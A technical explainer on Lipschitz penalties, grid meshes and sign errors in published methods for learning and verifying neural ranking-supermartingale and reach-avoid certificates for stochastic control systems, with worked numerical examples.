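Using more cells reduces the error in the calculated average. Suppose that, near the next state, V rises with x₁ at a slope of 5 and does not depend on x₂. The next value of V is then a + 0.075ω₁, where a is its true average. With two cells, one for negative and one for positive noise, the upper limits are a and a + 0.075, each with probability 1/2, so the calculated average is a + 0.0375. Ten equal cells give a + 0.0075, and a hundred give a + 0.00075. A grid point with a true decrease of 0.09 would fail with two cells, because its calculated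 decrease is only 0.0525, less than the required margin of 0.06. With ten cells, the calculated decrease is 0.0825 and the point passes.

Interval arithmetic adds its own error because it treats a network's hidden units as if they varied independently. If two units vary between 0 and 1 but are always equal, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

The column-sum product bound limits both errors. Each layer multiplies the widths of the intervals by the absolute values of its weights, so the computed range of V is at most as wide as the column-sum bound times the sum of the box's side lengths. If this bound is 5 and each of the two noise variables has ten cells, every box measures 0.003 by 0.001 and the computed range is at most 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 wide. The error in the average is then at most 0.02, a third of the required margin. Penalising the product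 bound therefore reduces this error along with K.

Lechner and colleagues leave room for the error by training the certificate as if the mesh were 0.1, much larger than the mesh used in verification. Training therefore targets a larger decrease than verification requires.

Their printed formula for the average multiplies each cell's upper limit by the volume of the largest cell instead of by the cell's probability. The two agree when the cells are equal and the noise is uniform on a range of length 1. For noise between −1 and 1 in two variables, the volumes add up to 4. If V were −1 everywhere, the formula would give −4, which is not an upper limit because the true average is −1. This can matter because the verifier checks V before adding the constant that makes it nonnegative. Žikelić and colleagues repeat the formula in their appendix but describe probability weights in the main text. Badings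 and colleagues use probability weights throughout.

When the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the verifier first replaces each noise variable by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. This works if the noise variables are independent, and it makes each cell's volume equal its probability. The outermost cells then include arbitrarily large disturbances, so V has a finite upper limit there only because the model keeps the next state within a bounded set.

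### Counting the grid

The linear system has the same sets as the pendulum, so at a mesh of 0.002 its grid also has about 105,000 points. With ten cells for each noise variable, one pass of the verifier evaluates V on about 10.5 million boxes.

If K falls from 30 to 15, a mesh of 0.004 gives the same margin of 0.06. The square cells are then twice as wide, so the grid needs about 26,000 points, a quarter as many as before. In d dimensions, halving K reduces the number of points by a factor of 2^d. The table applies the same limits of 0.5 and 0.2 on the 1-norm to systems with more state variables.

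| State variables | Points with K = 30, mesh 0.002 | Points with K = 15, mesh 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105,000 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 66 million | 8.2 million |
| 4 | 41 billion | 2.5 billion |

The count rises so quickly partly because each cell extends only τ/d from its centre in each direction, so the cells get narrower as d grows. The number of noise cells also grows exponentially. Ten per variable make 100 cells for two noise variables and 10,000 for four. A smaller K reduces the count by a larger factor in higher dimensions, but the growth is still exponential. Badings and colleagues, who use tighter Lipschitz bounds and refine the grid only where necessary, solved several problems with three state variables within 10 minutes. In preliminary tests with four state variables, 5 of 10 runs succeeded within the 90-minute limit.

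It is possible to use fewer grid points without changing K. In two dimensions, the states within a 1-norm distance τ of a grid point form a diamond with area 2τ², twice that of the square cell. Diamonds also tile the plane, so a grid of diamonds needs only about 52,500 points in the example. This does not work in three dimensions because the corresponding shape, the octahedron, leaves gaps.

Local refinement saves more, because only regions where V decreases slightly need a fine grid. A grid point where V decreases by D passes if its mesh is below D/K. With K = 30, a decrease of 0.3 allows a mesh of almost 0.01, while a decrease of 0.03 needs one below 0.001. Lechner and colleagues split each failing cell into cells with a tenth of the mesh, provided that V decreases on average at every point of the original grid. Badings and colleagues choose the new mesh separately for each failing point.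 They start from about 0.8 × D/K, because nearby points may have a smaller decrease, and limit how far a cell can shrink in one round. Where D is zero or negative, V violates the condition and a finer mesh cannot help, so the learner has to change the network.

When cells cross the edge of the target, dropping every grid point inside the target may leave some states just outside it further than τ from any checked point. Žikelić and colleagues avoid this gap by collecting all corners of every cell that contains a state outside the target.

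### Separate constants for the state and the action

The formula for K uses one constant L_f for changes in both the state and the action. If f reacts strongly to one of them and weakly to the other, this overstates the effect of the weaker one. Badings and colleagues replace L_f (L_π + 1) with

L_fx + L_fu L_π,

where L_fx limits the effect of the state on f with the action fixed, and L_fu limits the effect of the action with the state fixed. The proof changes only in its second step, which now moves the state first and the action afterwards. Neither constant can exceed L_f, so the new K is never larger than the old one.

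For the linear system, L_fx is 1 and L_fu is 0.95, so K falls only from 30 to 5 × (1 + 0.95 × 4 + 1) = 29. The pendulum gains more because its motor is strong. A change in the torque u changes the next velocity by 8 times as much and the next angle by 0.4 times as much, so L_fu is 8.4, while L_fx is only about 1.79. The joint constant L_f has to be 8.4 for the state as well as the torque.

| Pendulum with L_V = 5 | K with joint L_f | K with separate constants | Reduction in grid points |
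|---|---|---|---|
| L_π = 4 | 215 | 182 | 28% |
| L_π = 1 | 89 | 56 | 60% |

The saving is larger for the gentler policy because the state accounts for more of the total under that policy. The calculation needs only the equations of f, so when those are known there is little reason to use the joint constant.

Neither version of K depends on the direction in which the policy acts. For example, if the system is x' = x + u, the policy is π(x) = −0.5x and the certificate is V(x) = |x|, then the next state is 0.5x. V therefore falls by 0.5|x|, and the exact Lipschitz constant of this decrease is 0.5. The formula gives K = 1 × (1 × 1.5 + 1) = 2.5, five times as large, because it adds the effect of the action to that of the state, although the action here cancels half of the state's effect. With the stronger policy π(x) = −0.9x, the decrease grows to 0.9|x|, but K also rises, to 2.9.

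A steeper policy can thus stabilise the system faster and still be harder to verify, if K rises by a larger factor than the decrease does. Lechner and colleagues therefore apply their Lipschitz penalty to the policy too when training it, before searching for a certificate.

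## Writing the penalty into the training loss

The learner has to find a certificate V that decreases by more than the required margin τK at every grid point, and K grows in proportion to the product bound L_V. Lechner and colleagues therefore train V on a loss with two terms:

loss = average violation over all grid points + λ × threshold penalty.

The violation at a grid point x̃ is

max{average of V over the sampled next states − V(x̃) + τK, 0}.

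This is the verifier's check, with random samples in place of the guaranteed upper limit. The violation is zero if V falls by at least τK on average over the samples, and otherwise equals the shortfall. With τK = 0.06, an average decrease of 0.09 gives a violation of zero, a decrease of 0.05 gives 0.01, and an increase of 0.02 gives 0.08.

The threshold penalty is

max{L_V − ceiling, 0}, where ceiling = δ / (τ(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)).

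The margin cap δ is the largest required margin the user will tolerate. The factor λ weights the penalty, and Lechner and colleagues set it to 0.0005.

Since the first term is an average, a few failing points hardly affect it. On a grid of 105,000 points, a single shortfall of 0.01 adds about one ten-millionth to the loss. The program draws extra next states for a failing point, which makes the average over that point's next states more accurate but gives the point no extra weight in the loss. Ansaripour and colleagues start from a coarser set of training points and add each failing point to it, so failing points become a growing share of the points being averaged.

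### From the margin cap to the ceiling

The formula for K can be written as K = L_V × A, where A = L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 does not depend on the certificate. The required margin τK is therefore at most δ exactly when L_V is at most δ/(τA), which is the ceiling.

With τ = 0.002, L_f = 1 and L_π = 4, A is 6 and τA is 0.012. A margin cap of 0.02 gives a ceiling on L_V of 0.02/0.012 ≈ 1.67. A certificate with L_V = 5 has a required margin of 0.06, which is 0.04 above the cap, and its penalty is 5 − 1.67 = 3.33. This equals the excess margin divided by τA, 0.04/0.012, so the penalty measures the excess margin in units of L_V.

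The ceiling depends on the grid and the policy as well as on δ. Halving the mesh doubles it to 3.33. A steeper policy with L_π = 20 lowers it to 0.45.

### A reversed sign in the preprint

The preprint by Lechner and colleagues gives the penalty with the two terms swapped, as max{ceiling − L_V, 0}. That version penalises Lipschitz bounds below the ceiling instead of those above it. The table compares the two versions for a ceiling of 1.67.

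| L_V | Required margin | Intended penalty | Penalty as printed in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 3.33 | 0 |

The rest of the preprint supports the intended version. The text describes the term as an incentive to keep L_V from exceeding a threshold. Theorem 4 assumes that L_V is at or below the ceiling, and its proof concludes that the penalty is therefore zero. With the printed formula, the penalty would be zero only if L_V equalled the ceiling. The version that Lechner and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2022 has the correct formula, max{L_V − ceiling, 0}.

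Anyone who implements the method from the preprint should check the sign in the penalty, because a wrong sign produces no error message. With the wrong sign, training would push L_V up to the ceiling and do nothing to stop it from rising further. A simple test is to take a network whose L_V is above the ceiling and double all weights in its last layer. This doubles L_V, so the penalty must rise if the sign is correct.

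The wrong sign would waste time, but it could not lead to a false proof, because the verifier recomputes L_V from the weights after each round of training and uses that value in its check. If L_V is 2 and the ceiling is 1.67, the verifier requires a decrease of 0.024 instead of 0.02, and the certificate still passes if V decreases by that much at every grid point. A certificate below the ceiling can still fail if V decreases too little at some grid point.

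### What a loss of zero means

Even a valid certificate with L_V below the ceiling can have a positive loss, because the loss uses sampled averages. Lechner and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that if V passes the verifier's check at every grid point and L_V is at or below the ceiling, the loss tends to 0 with probability 1 as the number of samples at every grid point grows.

1. The penalty is exactly zero, because L_V does not exceed the ceiling.
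2. V is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so its values are bounded. By the strong law of large numbers, the sampled average at each grid point approaches the true average.
3. The true decrease at each point exceeds τK, so each violation tends to 0. There are finitely many grid points, so their average does too.

Žikelić and colleagues prove the same result for reach-avoid certificates.

The sampling error matters at the 20 samples per point used in the experiments. If V rises with x₁ at a slope of 5 in the linear system, the noise in x₁ gives the next value of V a standard deviation of about 0.031, and the average of 20 samples a standard deviation of about 0.007. If the true decrease is 0.065 and the required margin is 0.06, roughly one set of 20 samples in four falsely shows a violation. With 80 samples, about one in fourteen does. The loop adds samples only at points that fail the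 check, so it does not approach the theorem's limit at points that pass.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a loss of zero does not imply a valid certificate. If all weights in the last layer are 0, V is constant, so L_V and τK are both 0. Every violation and the penalty are then also 0. The verifier rejects this V because it requires a decrease strictly greater than τK, and a constant function does not decrease. Ansaripour and colleagues include a term intended to keep the product bound of V above a small lower limit.

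### Overlap with the margin in the main loss

L_V appears twice in the loss, once in the penalty and once inside τK. If a share q of the grid points currently shows a violation, raising L_V by 1 while the values of V at the sampled states stay the same raises the first term by q × τA. If L_V is above the ceiling, the penalty also rises by λ.

With A = 6 and the mesh of 0.1 that Lechner and colleagues use in training, τK pushes L_V down with strength 0.6q and the penalty with strength 0.0005. The two are equal when q is about 1 in 1,200, so τK has a far stronger effect than the penalty for most of the training. The penalty is stronger only when almost no points show a violation, and it continues to act after the last violation has gone.

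This comparison assumes that gradients pass through K, as the formula implies. If the code computes K once per round and treats it as a constant, the penalty is the only term that acts on L_V directly.

Including τK in the loss also has a drawback, because the learner can always reduce the first term by shrinking V. Halving V everywhere halves every violation but brings the certificate no closer to passing. In some cases, shrinking V is the only way to bring the term to zero. For example, the pendulum's L_f is 8.4, so τA is at least 0.1 × 9.4 = 0.94, even for a policy that always chooses the same action. V cannot fall by more than L_V times the distance moved, so unless V is constant, the system would have to move more than 0.94 per step from every grid point. But from a state at the edge of the target, the farthest state under study is only 0.7 away. Only a constant V can therefore bring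 the printed loss to zero at τ = 0.1.

The certificate that Lechner and colleagues show for the pendulum varies from about 0 to 2, perhaps because training stopped well before the minimum or because the code held K fixed.

Ansaripour and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing τK in the loss with a fixed number, ε_train = 0.1. A constant V then has a violation of 0.1 at every training point. The penalty also has a clearer purpose, because without it the learner could meet the fixed target by scaling V up.

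The strength of the penalty depends on λ, which is 0.001 in the paper's experiments. If the policy moves the system by 0.02 per step, V can fall by at most 0.02 L_V per step. Once L_V is above the ceiling, raising it by 1 adds 0.001 to the penalty but reduces each violation by up to 0.02. Exceeding the ceiling can therefore lower the total loss as long as more than 5% of the training points still show violations.

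A fixed target also has to be at least as large as the margin the verifier requires. Ansaripour and colleagues use ceilings of 8 for V and 4 for π. If both bounds reach their ceilings, the linear system has K = 48, and its mesh of 0.0007 gives a required margin of 0.034, well below the target of 0.1. For the pendulum, K is 344 and the mesh is 0.003, so the required margin is about 1.03, roughly ten times the target. This may be why they put τK back into the loss for the pendulum. Doing so reduced the number of rounds for the pendulum but increased it for the linear system.

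L_V also appears in their certificate's requirement that V exceed 1 + L_V × Δ everywhere outside the target, where Δ is the largest distance the system can move in one step. This requirement replaces the assumption that the system stays in the target after arriving, and it is easier to meet when L_V is smaller. The printed loss adds L_V and Δ instead of multiplying them, which makes a large difference when Δ is small. For L_V = 8 and Δ = 0.1, the sum is 8.1 and the product is 0.8.

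### Separate ceilings for the certificate and the policy

Žikelić and colleagues and later Ansaripour and colleagues write the penalty directly in terms of the weights. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k it is

max{‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_k‖ − ρ, 0},

where ‖W‖ is the largest column sum of absolute values and the ceiling ρ is a number that the user chooses. Both papers add one such penalty for V and one for the policy π, with the same weight λ.

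Fixed ceilings suit this setting because the learner trains the two networks together. With the formula based on δ, the ceiling for V would move whenever the policy changed. If L_π rose from 4 to 9 in the earlier example, the ceiling for V would drop from 1.67 to 0.91, and a certificate that had met the old ceiling might exceed the new one. With fixed ceilings, the user can calculate the largest intended K before training starts. However, fixed ceilings do not adapt to the mesh, so the user has to work out how they affect the required margin.

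When the policy is fixed before the search for a certificate begins, as in the main experiments of Lechner and colleagues, the penalty on π has to be applied earlier, while the policy is being trained. They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For the linear system the reward is 1 − x₁² − x₂², which depends only on the state and so does not penalise steepness. A policy that switches abruptly between full force in opposite directions can therefore earn a high reward. Its large L_π would then raise K for every certificate, and no later training of V could undo this. Adding the penalty during PPO favours a less steep policy when the rewards are similar.

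Ansaripour and colleagues found that joint training was more stable when they froze the weights of the policy π for the first three rounds. The penalty on π has no effect while they are frozen, so they also apply it during the preceding PPO phase.

### Which weights the penalty changes

The gradient of the product bound determines how the penalty acts on each weight. Let P be the product and n_k the norm of layer k, which is the largest column sum in W_k. For a weight w in that column, raising |w| by a small amount raises n_k by the same amount. It raises P by that amount times the product of the other layers' norms. The gradient is therefore

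(P / n_k) × sign(w) for weights in the column with the largest sum, and 0 for all other weights in the layer.

Column j of a weight matrix contains all the weights that leave unit j. So in each layer, the penalty acts only on the unit with the largest total outgoing weight and moves each of its outgoing weights towards 0 by the same amount.

In the small network from the worked example, the column sums of W₁ are 3 and 4, W₂ is (1, −2), and the product bound is 8. The gradient has size 2 for each of the two weights in the second column of W₁, size 4 for the second entry of W₂, and 0 for the other three weights. A gradient step of size 0.05 gives the following result.

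| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Second column of W₁ | −1 and 3 | −0.9 and 2.9 |
| Second entry of W₂ | −2 | −1.8 |
| Product bound | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3.8 × 1.8 = 6.84 |
| Exact constant (1-norm) | 7 | 6.12 |

The exact constant falls along with the bound here, but the gradient does not guarantee this. If the largest column belongs to a unit that contributes little to the steepest slope of V, the bound can fall while the exact constant stays the same.

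Repeated steps shrink the largest column until it is the same size as the second largest. The two must then shrink together, and other columns join them as they become equal in size. The penalty therefore tends to even out the largest columns, which lowers the bound without scaling down the whole function. This is an advantage because uniformly rescaling V would not help the verifier.

Only a small part of a large network receives a gradient from the penalty at any one time. The penalty acts on 129 of the 384 weights in a certificate with two inputs, 128 hidden units and one output, and on 257 of the 16,768 weights in a policy with two hidden layers of 128 units. In the matrix between the policy's hidden layers, it affects only the largest of the 128 columns until that column shrinks to the size of the next largest.

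### Depth and the choice of λ

The factor P/n_k is the product of all the other layers' norms, so it grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. The table shows its value when all layers have the same norm.

| Weight matrices | Gradient if every norm is 3 | Gradient if every norm is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2,187 | 0.008 |

If λ = 0.0005 and each weight matrix has norm 3, the penalty's gradient on each affected weight is 0.0015 in a network with two weight matrices and about 1.1 in one with eight. A value of λ that works for a certificate with one hidden layer can therefore overwhelm the main loss in a deeper network. With the layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, the product of all the bounds except one is at least 72,000, whichever layer is left out.

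The gradient is also uneven across layers, and it is larger for the layer with the smaller norm. If one of two layers has norm 10 and the other 0.5, the gradient has size 0.5 on the first layer's weights and 10 on the second's.

The optimiser changes these effects. Lechner and colleagues use Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. A huge penalty gradient therefore does not cause huge steps, but it still outweighs the main loss in the weights it affects. With Adam, a column's sum also falls faster when the column contains more weights. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the penalty dominating, 128 weights that each move by 0.0001 lower the first layer's column sum by 0.0128 per step. The largest column of the output layer contains a single weight, so its sum falls by only 0.0001 per step.

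A logarithm removes the exponential growth. The condition P ≤ ρ is equivalent to

log n₁ + log n₂ + … + log n_k ≤ log ρ,

and penalising the excess of the left side over the right gives a gradient of size 1/n_k in each layer, whatever the other norms are. The layer norms of 10 and 0.5 then give gradients of 0.1 and 2, so the smaller layer still receives the stronger push, but adding more layers no longer changes the strength. This version is zero for exactly the same networks as the original penalty, and the sum of logarithms cannot overflow in a deep network.

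### Penalties on each layer

Szegedy and colleagues proposed a separate penalty on each layer. Each penalty's gradient depends only on its own layer, so λ needs less adjustment when the depth changes. The user has to divide the overall ceiling among the layers, for example by allowing each of two layers a norm of √6 ≈ 2.45 for a product of 6.

For ReLU networks, this division does not restrict which functions the network can represent. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A network with layer norms of 4 and 1.5 can therefore be rescaled to have norms of about 2.45 each. However, gradient descent has to reach this balanced version, whereas a penalty on the product is the same for both. The argument fails for activations such as tanh, where scaling the input does not scale the output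 by the same factor.

### Hard limits on the weights

A penalty allows training to exceed the ceiling if this lowers the rest of the loss enough. Several other methods impose the limit directly.

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) check the norm of each weight matrix after every update. If it exceeds a chosen limit, they divide the whole matrix by the factor that brings the norm back to the limit. The method works with column sums, row sums or singular values and needs no λ. For column sums, it is enough to rescale only the columns that exceed the limit, which changes the matrix less. In the example, W₁ has column sums of 3 and 4. With a limit of 3.5, dividing the whole matrix lowers them to 2.63 and 3.5, while rescaling only the second column gives 3 and 3.5.

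Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced a different approach in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Each layer uses W divided by its largest singular value, so its Euclidean norm is 1, and gradients pass through the division. They save time by estimating the singular value with one step of power iteration per update, starting from the previous vector. The estimate is usually good because the weights change slowly, but it can be too low. For example, dividing W₁ by the earlier one-step estimate of 2.28 would leave a norm of 1.40.

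Normalisation works well for a ranking supermartingale. Rescaling V does not affect the check, so fixing its product bound at 1 excludes no useful scale. The required margin then stays at τA throughout training, and training can focus on making V decrease by more than τA. A reach-avoid certificate, however, must stay below 1 at the starting states and exceed a higher value at the unsafe states, which is impossible if the limit on the product bound is too low.

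Other researchers build layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, for example with orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length. They often replace ReLU with an activation that sorts pairs of values, which can tighten the product bound. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x|, a natural certificate in one dimension, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with a product bound of 2 although the exact constant is 1. A network with the sorting activation can compute |x| by sorting x/2 and −x/2 and subtracting the smaller from the larger. The product of its column-sum norms is 1, so K is half as large. The drawbacks are a less familiar architecture and, for orthogonal matrices, more computation per update.

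Hard limits can reduce accuracy in larger models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout the training of language models. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. They also found that weight decay and spectral normalisation reached the same performance at a lower bound with the Muon optimiser than with the more common AdamW. Certificate networks have far fewer layers and a much simpler task, so these figures do not predict how well hard limits would work for them.

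For certificates, the main argument for a soft penalty is that the right limit on L_V is rarely known in advance. A hard limit would rule out a slightly steeper V that decreases much faster, even though the verifier might accept it on the same grid or a somewhat finer one. A hard limit is more attractive when the user can check only a fixed number of grid points, because it keeps L_V within the planned value in every round. Neither Lechner and colleagues nor Ansaripour and colleagues compare the two approaches experimentally.

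The verifier should recompute the bound even under a hard limit, because power iteration and rounding can leave a norm slightly too large.

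## Choosing the threshold

Lechner and colleagues derive the penalty's threshold from the margin cap δ, but a ranking supermartingale has no natural scale, so L_V alone is a poor predictor of whether V will pass verification.

### Shrinking V meets any ceiling

Suppose a candidate for the linear system has L_V = 5 and its smallest decrease at any grid point is 0.05, with L_π = 4 and a mesh of 0.002. The required margin is 0.06, so the candidate fails. With a threshold of 1.67, its penalty is 3.33. Dividing the last layer's weights and bias by 3 removes the penalty, but the candidate still fails because the decrease and the required margin are also divided by 3.

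| | Original V | V divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L_V | 5 | 1.67 |
| Penalty | 3.33 | 0 |
| Required margin | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Smallest decrease | 0.05 | 0.0167 |
| Smallest decrease divided by L_V | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row determines whether V passes. With the factor A = L_f(L_π + 1) + 1 equal to 6, V passes exactly when its smallest decrease divided by L_V exceeds τA = 0.012. Rescaling V does not change this ratio, so it is a better measure of progress during training than L_V or the loss.

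The published value of δ also makes little sense as a margin. Lechner and colleagues set it to 4.0 and train with a mesh of 0.1, so with A = 6 the ceiling is 4/(0.1 × 6) ≈ 6.67. A certificate at that ceiling could fall by 4 in one step only if the system moved at least 0.6, and the region is 1 across. On the verifier's mesh of 0.002, the same ceiling corresponds to a margin of 0.08, so a value of δ is meaningful only together with its mesh.

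### The step-length condition on the mesh

One condition applies no matter how V is scaled. Let L* be the exact Lipschitz constant of V and r the looseness factor, so that L_V = rL*. Let s be the expected step length at a grid point, measured as the 1-norm distance from that point to the next state.

1. V cannot fall on average by more than L* × s.
2. The verifier requires a fall of more than τ × A × rL*.
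3. Both can hold only if τ × A × rL* < L* × s. Dividing by L* gives

τ < s / (r(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)).

The condition applies at every grid point, so the shortest expected step outside the target sets the limit. The table below gives the limits for a step of 0.05 and a factor of 6. Its last column gives the size of a uniform grid at the limit for the linear system.

| r | Mesh must be below | Grid points |
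|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0083 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 151,000 |

On the published mesh of 0.002, r has to be below 0.05/0.012 ≈ 4.2, so the mesh would be fine enough for r = 1 but too coarse for r = 5.

For the pendulum, L_f is 8.4, so a policy with L_π = 4 gives a factor of 43. On the published mesh of 0.01, the system would have to move at least 0.43 per step from every grid point even with r = 1. In cells that the verifier splits to a mesh of 0.001, a step of 0.043 is enough.

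Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because some movement does not lower V. The robot from the first section moves 0.01 per step, but a quarter of its steps go backwards, so its average movement is only 0.005. This reduces the largest allowable mesh from 0.005 to 0.0025. Noise also moves the state without lowering V, by about 0.0067 per step on average in the linear system, even if the policy holds the system still. For a convex V, such as a bowl-shaped one, the decrease is at most L* times the length of the average movement, so it is safer to use that length for s.

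The condition contains neither L_V nor δ, so a ceiling can help only by lowering r, by lowering L_π when the ceiling applies to the policy, or by limiting V when other parts of the loss increase it.

### Lowering the looseness factor

The penalty can lower r as a side effect. In the small worked network, one gradient step lowered the product bound from 8 to 6.84 and the exact constant from 7 to 6.12. This reduced r from 1.14 to 1.12, which allows a mesh about 2% coarser. Most of the reduction in the bound came from the exact constant shrinking. The penalty stops once V is below the ceiling, regardless of r.

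Ansaripour and colleagues report that their Lipschitz penalty and another auxiliary term reduce the number of rounds needed. They give no figures for the penalty alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from a lower r.

### Limiting the policy

A ceiling on the policy π is different because rescaling π changes how the system moves. Lowering L_π reduces the factor A for every certificate, but it can also shorten the system's steps.

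The example system is x' = x + u, with no noise, actions between −0.05 and 0.05, and a target of |x| ≤ 0.2. The policy is −kx, clipped to that action range, so L_π = k, L_f = 1 and A = k + 2. The table assumes r = 1.

| k | Shortest step outside the target | A | Mesh must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 0.0095 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.0071 |

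The best choice is k = 0.25, the gentlest policy that uses its full action at the edge of the target. A steeper policy behaves identically at every state that the verifier checks, but its proof takes more computation. A gentler one is too slow near the target. In two dimensions, lowering the grid spacing limit from 0.022 to 0.0071 would require nearly ten times as many grid points.

### When the loss fixes the scale of V

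For their linear system, Ansaripour and colleagues train V towards a fixed decrease of D = 0.1 instead of τK. This fixes the scale of V, so only a certain range of thresholds makes sense.

- To fall by D in a step of length s, V needs an exact constant of at least D/s and so a product bound of at least rD/s. A lower ceiling conflicts with the target decrease.
- To pass the verifier with a decrease of D, V needs a product bound below D/(τA). A higher ceiling allows candidates that meet the target decrease and still fail.

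With D = 0.1, s = 0.05 and τA = 0.012, the ceiling should lie between 2r and 8.3. For r = 2, the range is 4 to 8.3. For r = 5, the lower end is 10, so no ceiling works. The range is empty exactly when the mesh violates the step-length condition, and changing D does not help because it scales both ends by the same factor.

If the policy's Lipschitz bound is at its ceiling of 4, the upper end for Ansaripour and colleagues' linear system is about 24, well above their ceiling of 8 for V.

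Their certificate V also has a fixed level, which they set to 1 without loss of generality, because multiplying V and the level by the same number preserves all the conditions. V must decrease wherever it is at least 1, and it must exceed 1 + L_V × Δ outside the target, where Δ is the largest possible step. With the level fixed, shrinking V can break the second condition, and enlarging V extends the region where it has to decrease.

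This requirement leads to another condition, which applies whatever the ceiling on V. V cannot decrease on average from its minimum, so its minimum must be below 1. Between the state where V is smallest and any state outside the target, V rises by more than L_V × Δ = rL* × Δ, so the two states must be more than rΔ apart. If the target is too small for this, only a smaller r or a shorter maximum step can help.

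### Collapse to a constant

When the loss contains τK instead of a fixed decrease, the learner can keep lowering the loss by shrinking V. The end point is a constant V, which fails the verifier's strict check even though its loss is zero when the penalty has the correct sign.

With the reversed sign in the preprint, a constant V would still incur the full penalty. At a ceiling of 6.67 and λ = 0.0005, the penalty is about 0.003, which protects against collapse only weakly and by accident.

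A very small V can still be valid. In exact arithmetic, if V passes on a grid, V/1,000 passes on the same grid. But in 32-bit arithmetic, when all of V's values are close to 1, rounding errors of around 6 × 10⁻⁸ can hide a decrease of similar size.

Ansaripour and colleagues add a second Lipschitz term to the loss in their appendix:

α × min{L_V − ρ′, 0}, with α = 10 and ρ′ = 0.01.

The term is zero whenever L_V is at least 0.01, so it can affect only a nearly constant V. This suggests that it is meant to set a lower limit on L_V, although the paper never explains it and the main text mentions only a penalty on large Lipschitz bounds. With the printed sign, the term instead pushes L_V lower, because the learner minimises the loss and the term becomes more negative as L_V shrinks. To set a lower limit, the loss would need the term α × max{ρ′ − L_V, 0}.

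| L_V | Term as printed | Term with the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.004 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

As printed, the term gives a constant V a reward of 0.1, which exactly cancels its violation of the fixed decrease.

Other terms in the same loss still discourage a constant V. One penalises V above 1 on a small central square, and another penalises V below 1.1 outside the target. In the linear system these regions are 0.6 apart, so satisfying both requires L_V to be at least 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17, far above ρ′. The sign of the Lipschitz term matters more in a loss that doesn't set such levels. Even with the correct sign, the term has to act before V collapses to a constant, because once all weights in the last layer are exactly 0, the gradient of the product bound is typically 0 too.

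### Reach-avoid certificates

A reach-avoid certificate V must be at most 1 at every initial state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, where p is the guaranteed probability of success. These fixed levels prove the guarantee because a nonnegative quantity that falls on average has a probability of at most 1 − p of ever rising from 1 to 1/(1 − p).

V has to rise from one level to the other over the distance between the two sets. Badings and colleagues derive from this that

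L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / (smallest distance between an initial and an unsafe state).

At a distance of 0.5, the exact Lipschitz constant must be at least 18 for p = 0.9 and about 2 million for p = 0.999999. The product bound must be at least r times as large. A hard ceiling of 8 would therefore rule out every valid certificate in both cases, whereas a soft penalty would let training exceed 8 while adding to the loss.

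The large constant forces a fine mesh because the same margin is required everywhere, including at the initial states, where V lies between 0 and 1 and so can fall by at most 1. If any initial state lies outside the target, τ × A × L_V must therefore be below 1. With A = 6, the mesh must be below 0.0093 for p = 0.9 and below 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ for p = 0.999999. A uniform grid with the finer mesh would have about 60 trillion points over an area of 0.42.

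### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the logarithm of the certificate. Their V must be at most 0 at the initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe states, using the natural logarithm. The expected decrease condition becomes

log(average over ω of exp(V(next state))) ≤ V(x) − ε.

If V satisfies these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid certificate. The rise between the levels is now much smaller, as the table shows for a distance of 0.5.

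| p | Lowest L_V, ordinary certificate | Lowest L_V, logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 9.2 |
| 0.9999 | 19,998 | 18.4 |
| 0.999999 | 1,999,998 | 27.6 |

V may also be negative, so it can keep falling after it drops below 0.

The saving depends on how the proof extends the check to states between grid points. Moving a distance τ changes V at the next state by at most τK, so it multiplies exp(V) by at most exp(τK). This bound is the same for every disturbance, so it can be taken outside the average. The margin required for exp(V) is then a percentage of its current value. Treating exp(V) as an ordinary certificate would instead require a fixed margin based on its steepest slope anywhere, with K replaced by K/(1 − p).

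In an example from the paper, p = 0.9999 and V = 5 at the grid point, so exp(V) is about 148. The example's results are consistent with K = 20 and a mesh of 0.001, although the text gives 20 as the value of K/(1 − p). With these values, the fixed margin would require exp(V) to fall by 200, but it cannot fall by more than 148. The logarithmic version requires a fall of only about 2%, to 145.5. For the fixed margin to require the same fall, the mesh would have to be about 0.000015, more than 60 times finer in each dimension.

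The disadvantage is that the decrease condition is harder to satisfy. The logarithm of the average of exp(V) is never below the average of V, and the gap grows with the noise, which makes the left side of the condition larger. Badings and colleagues write that this makes the condition "easier to satisfy", but the phrase should be "harder to satisfy". They then say that the benefit of the smaller threshold nevertheless outweighs the effect in practice, which fits the correction.

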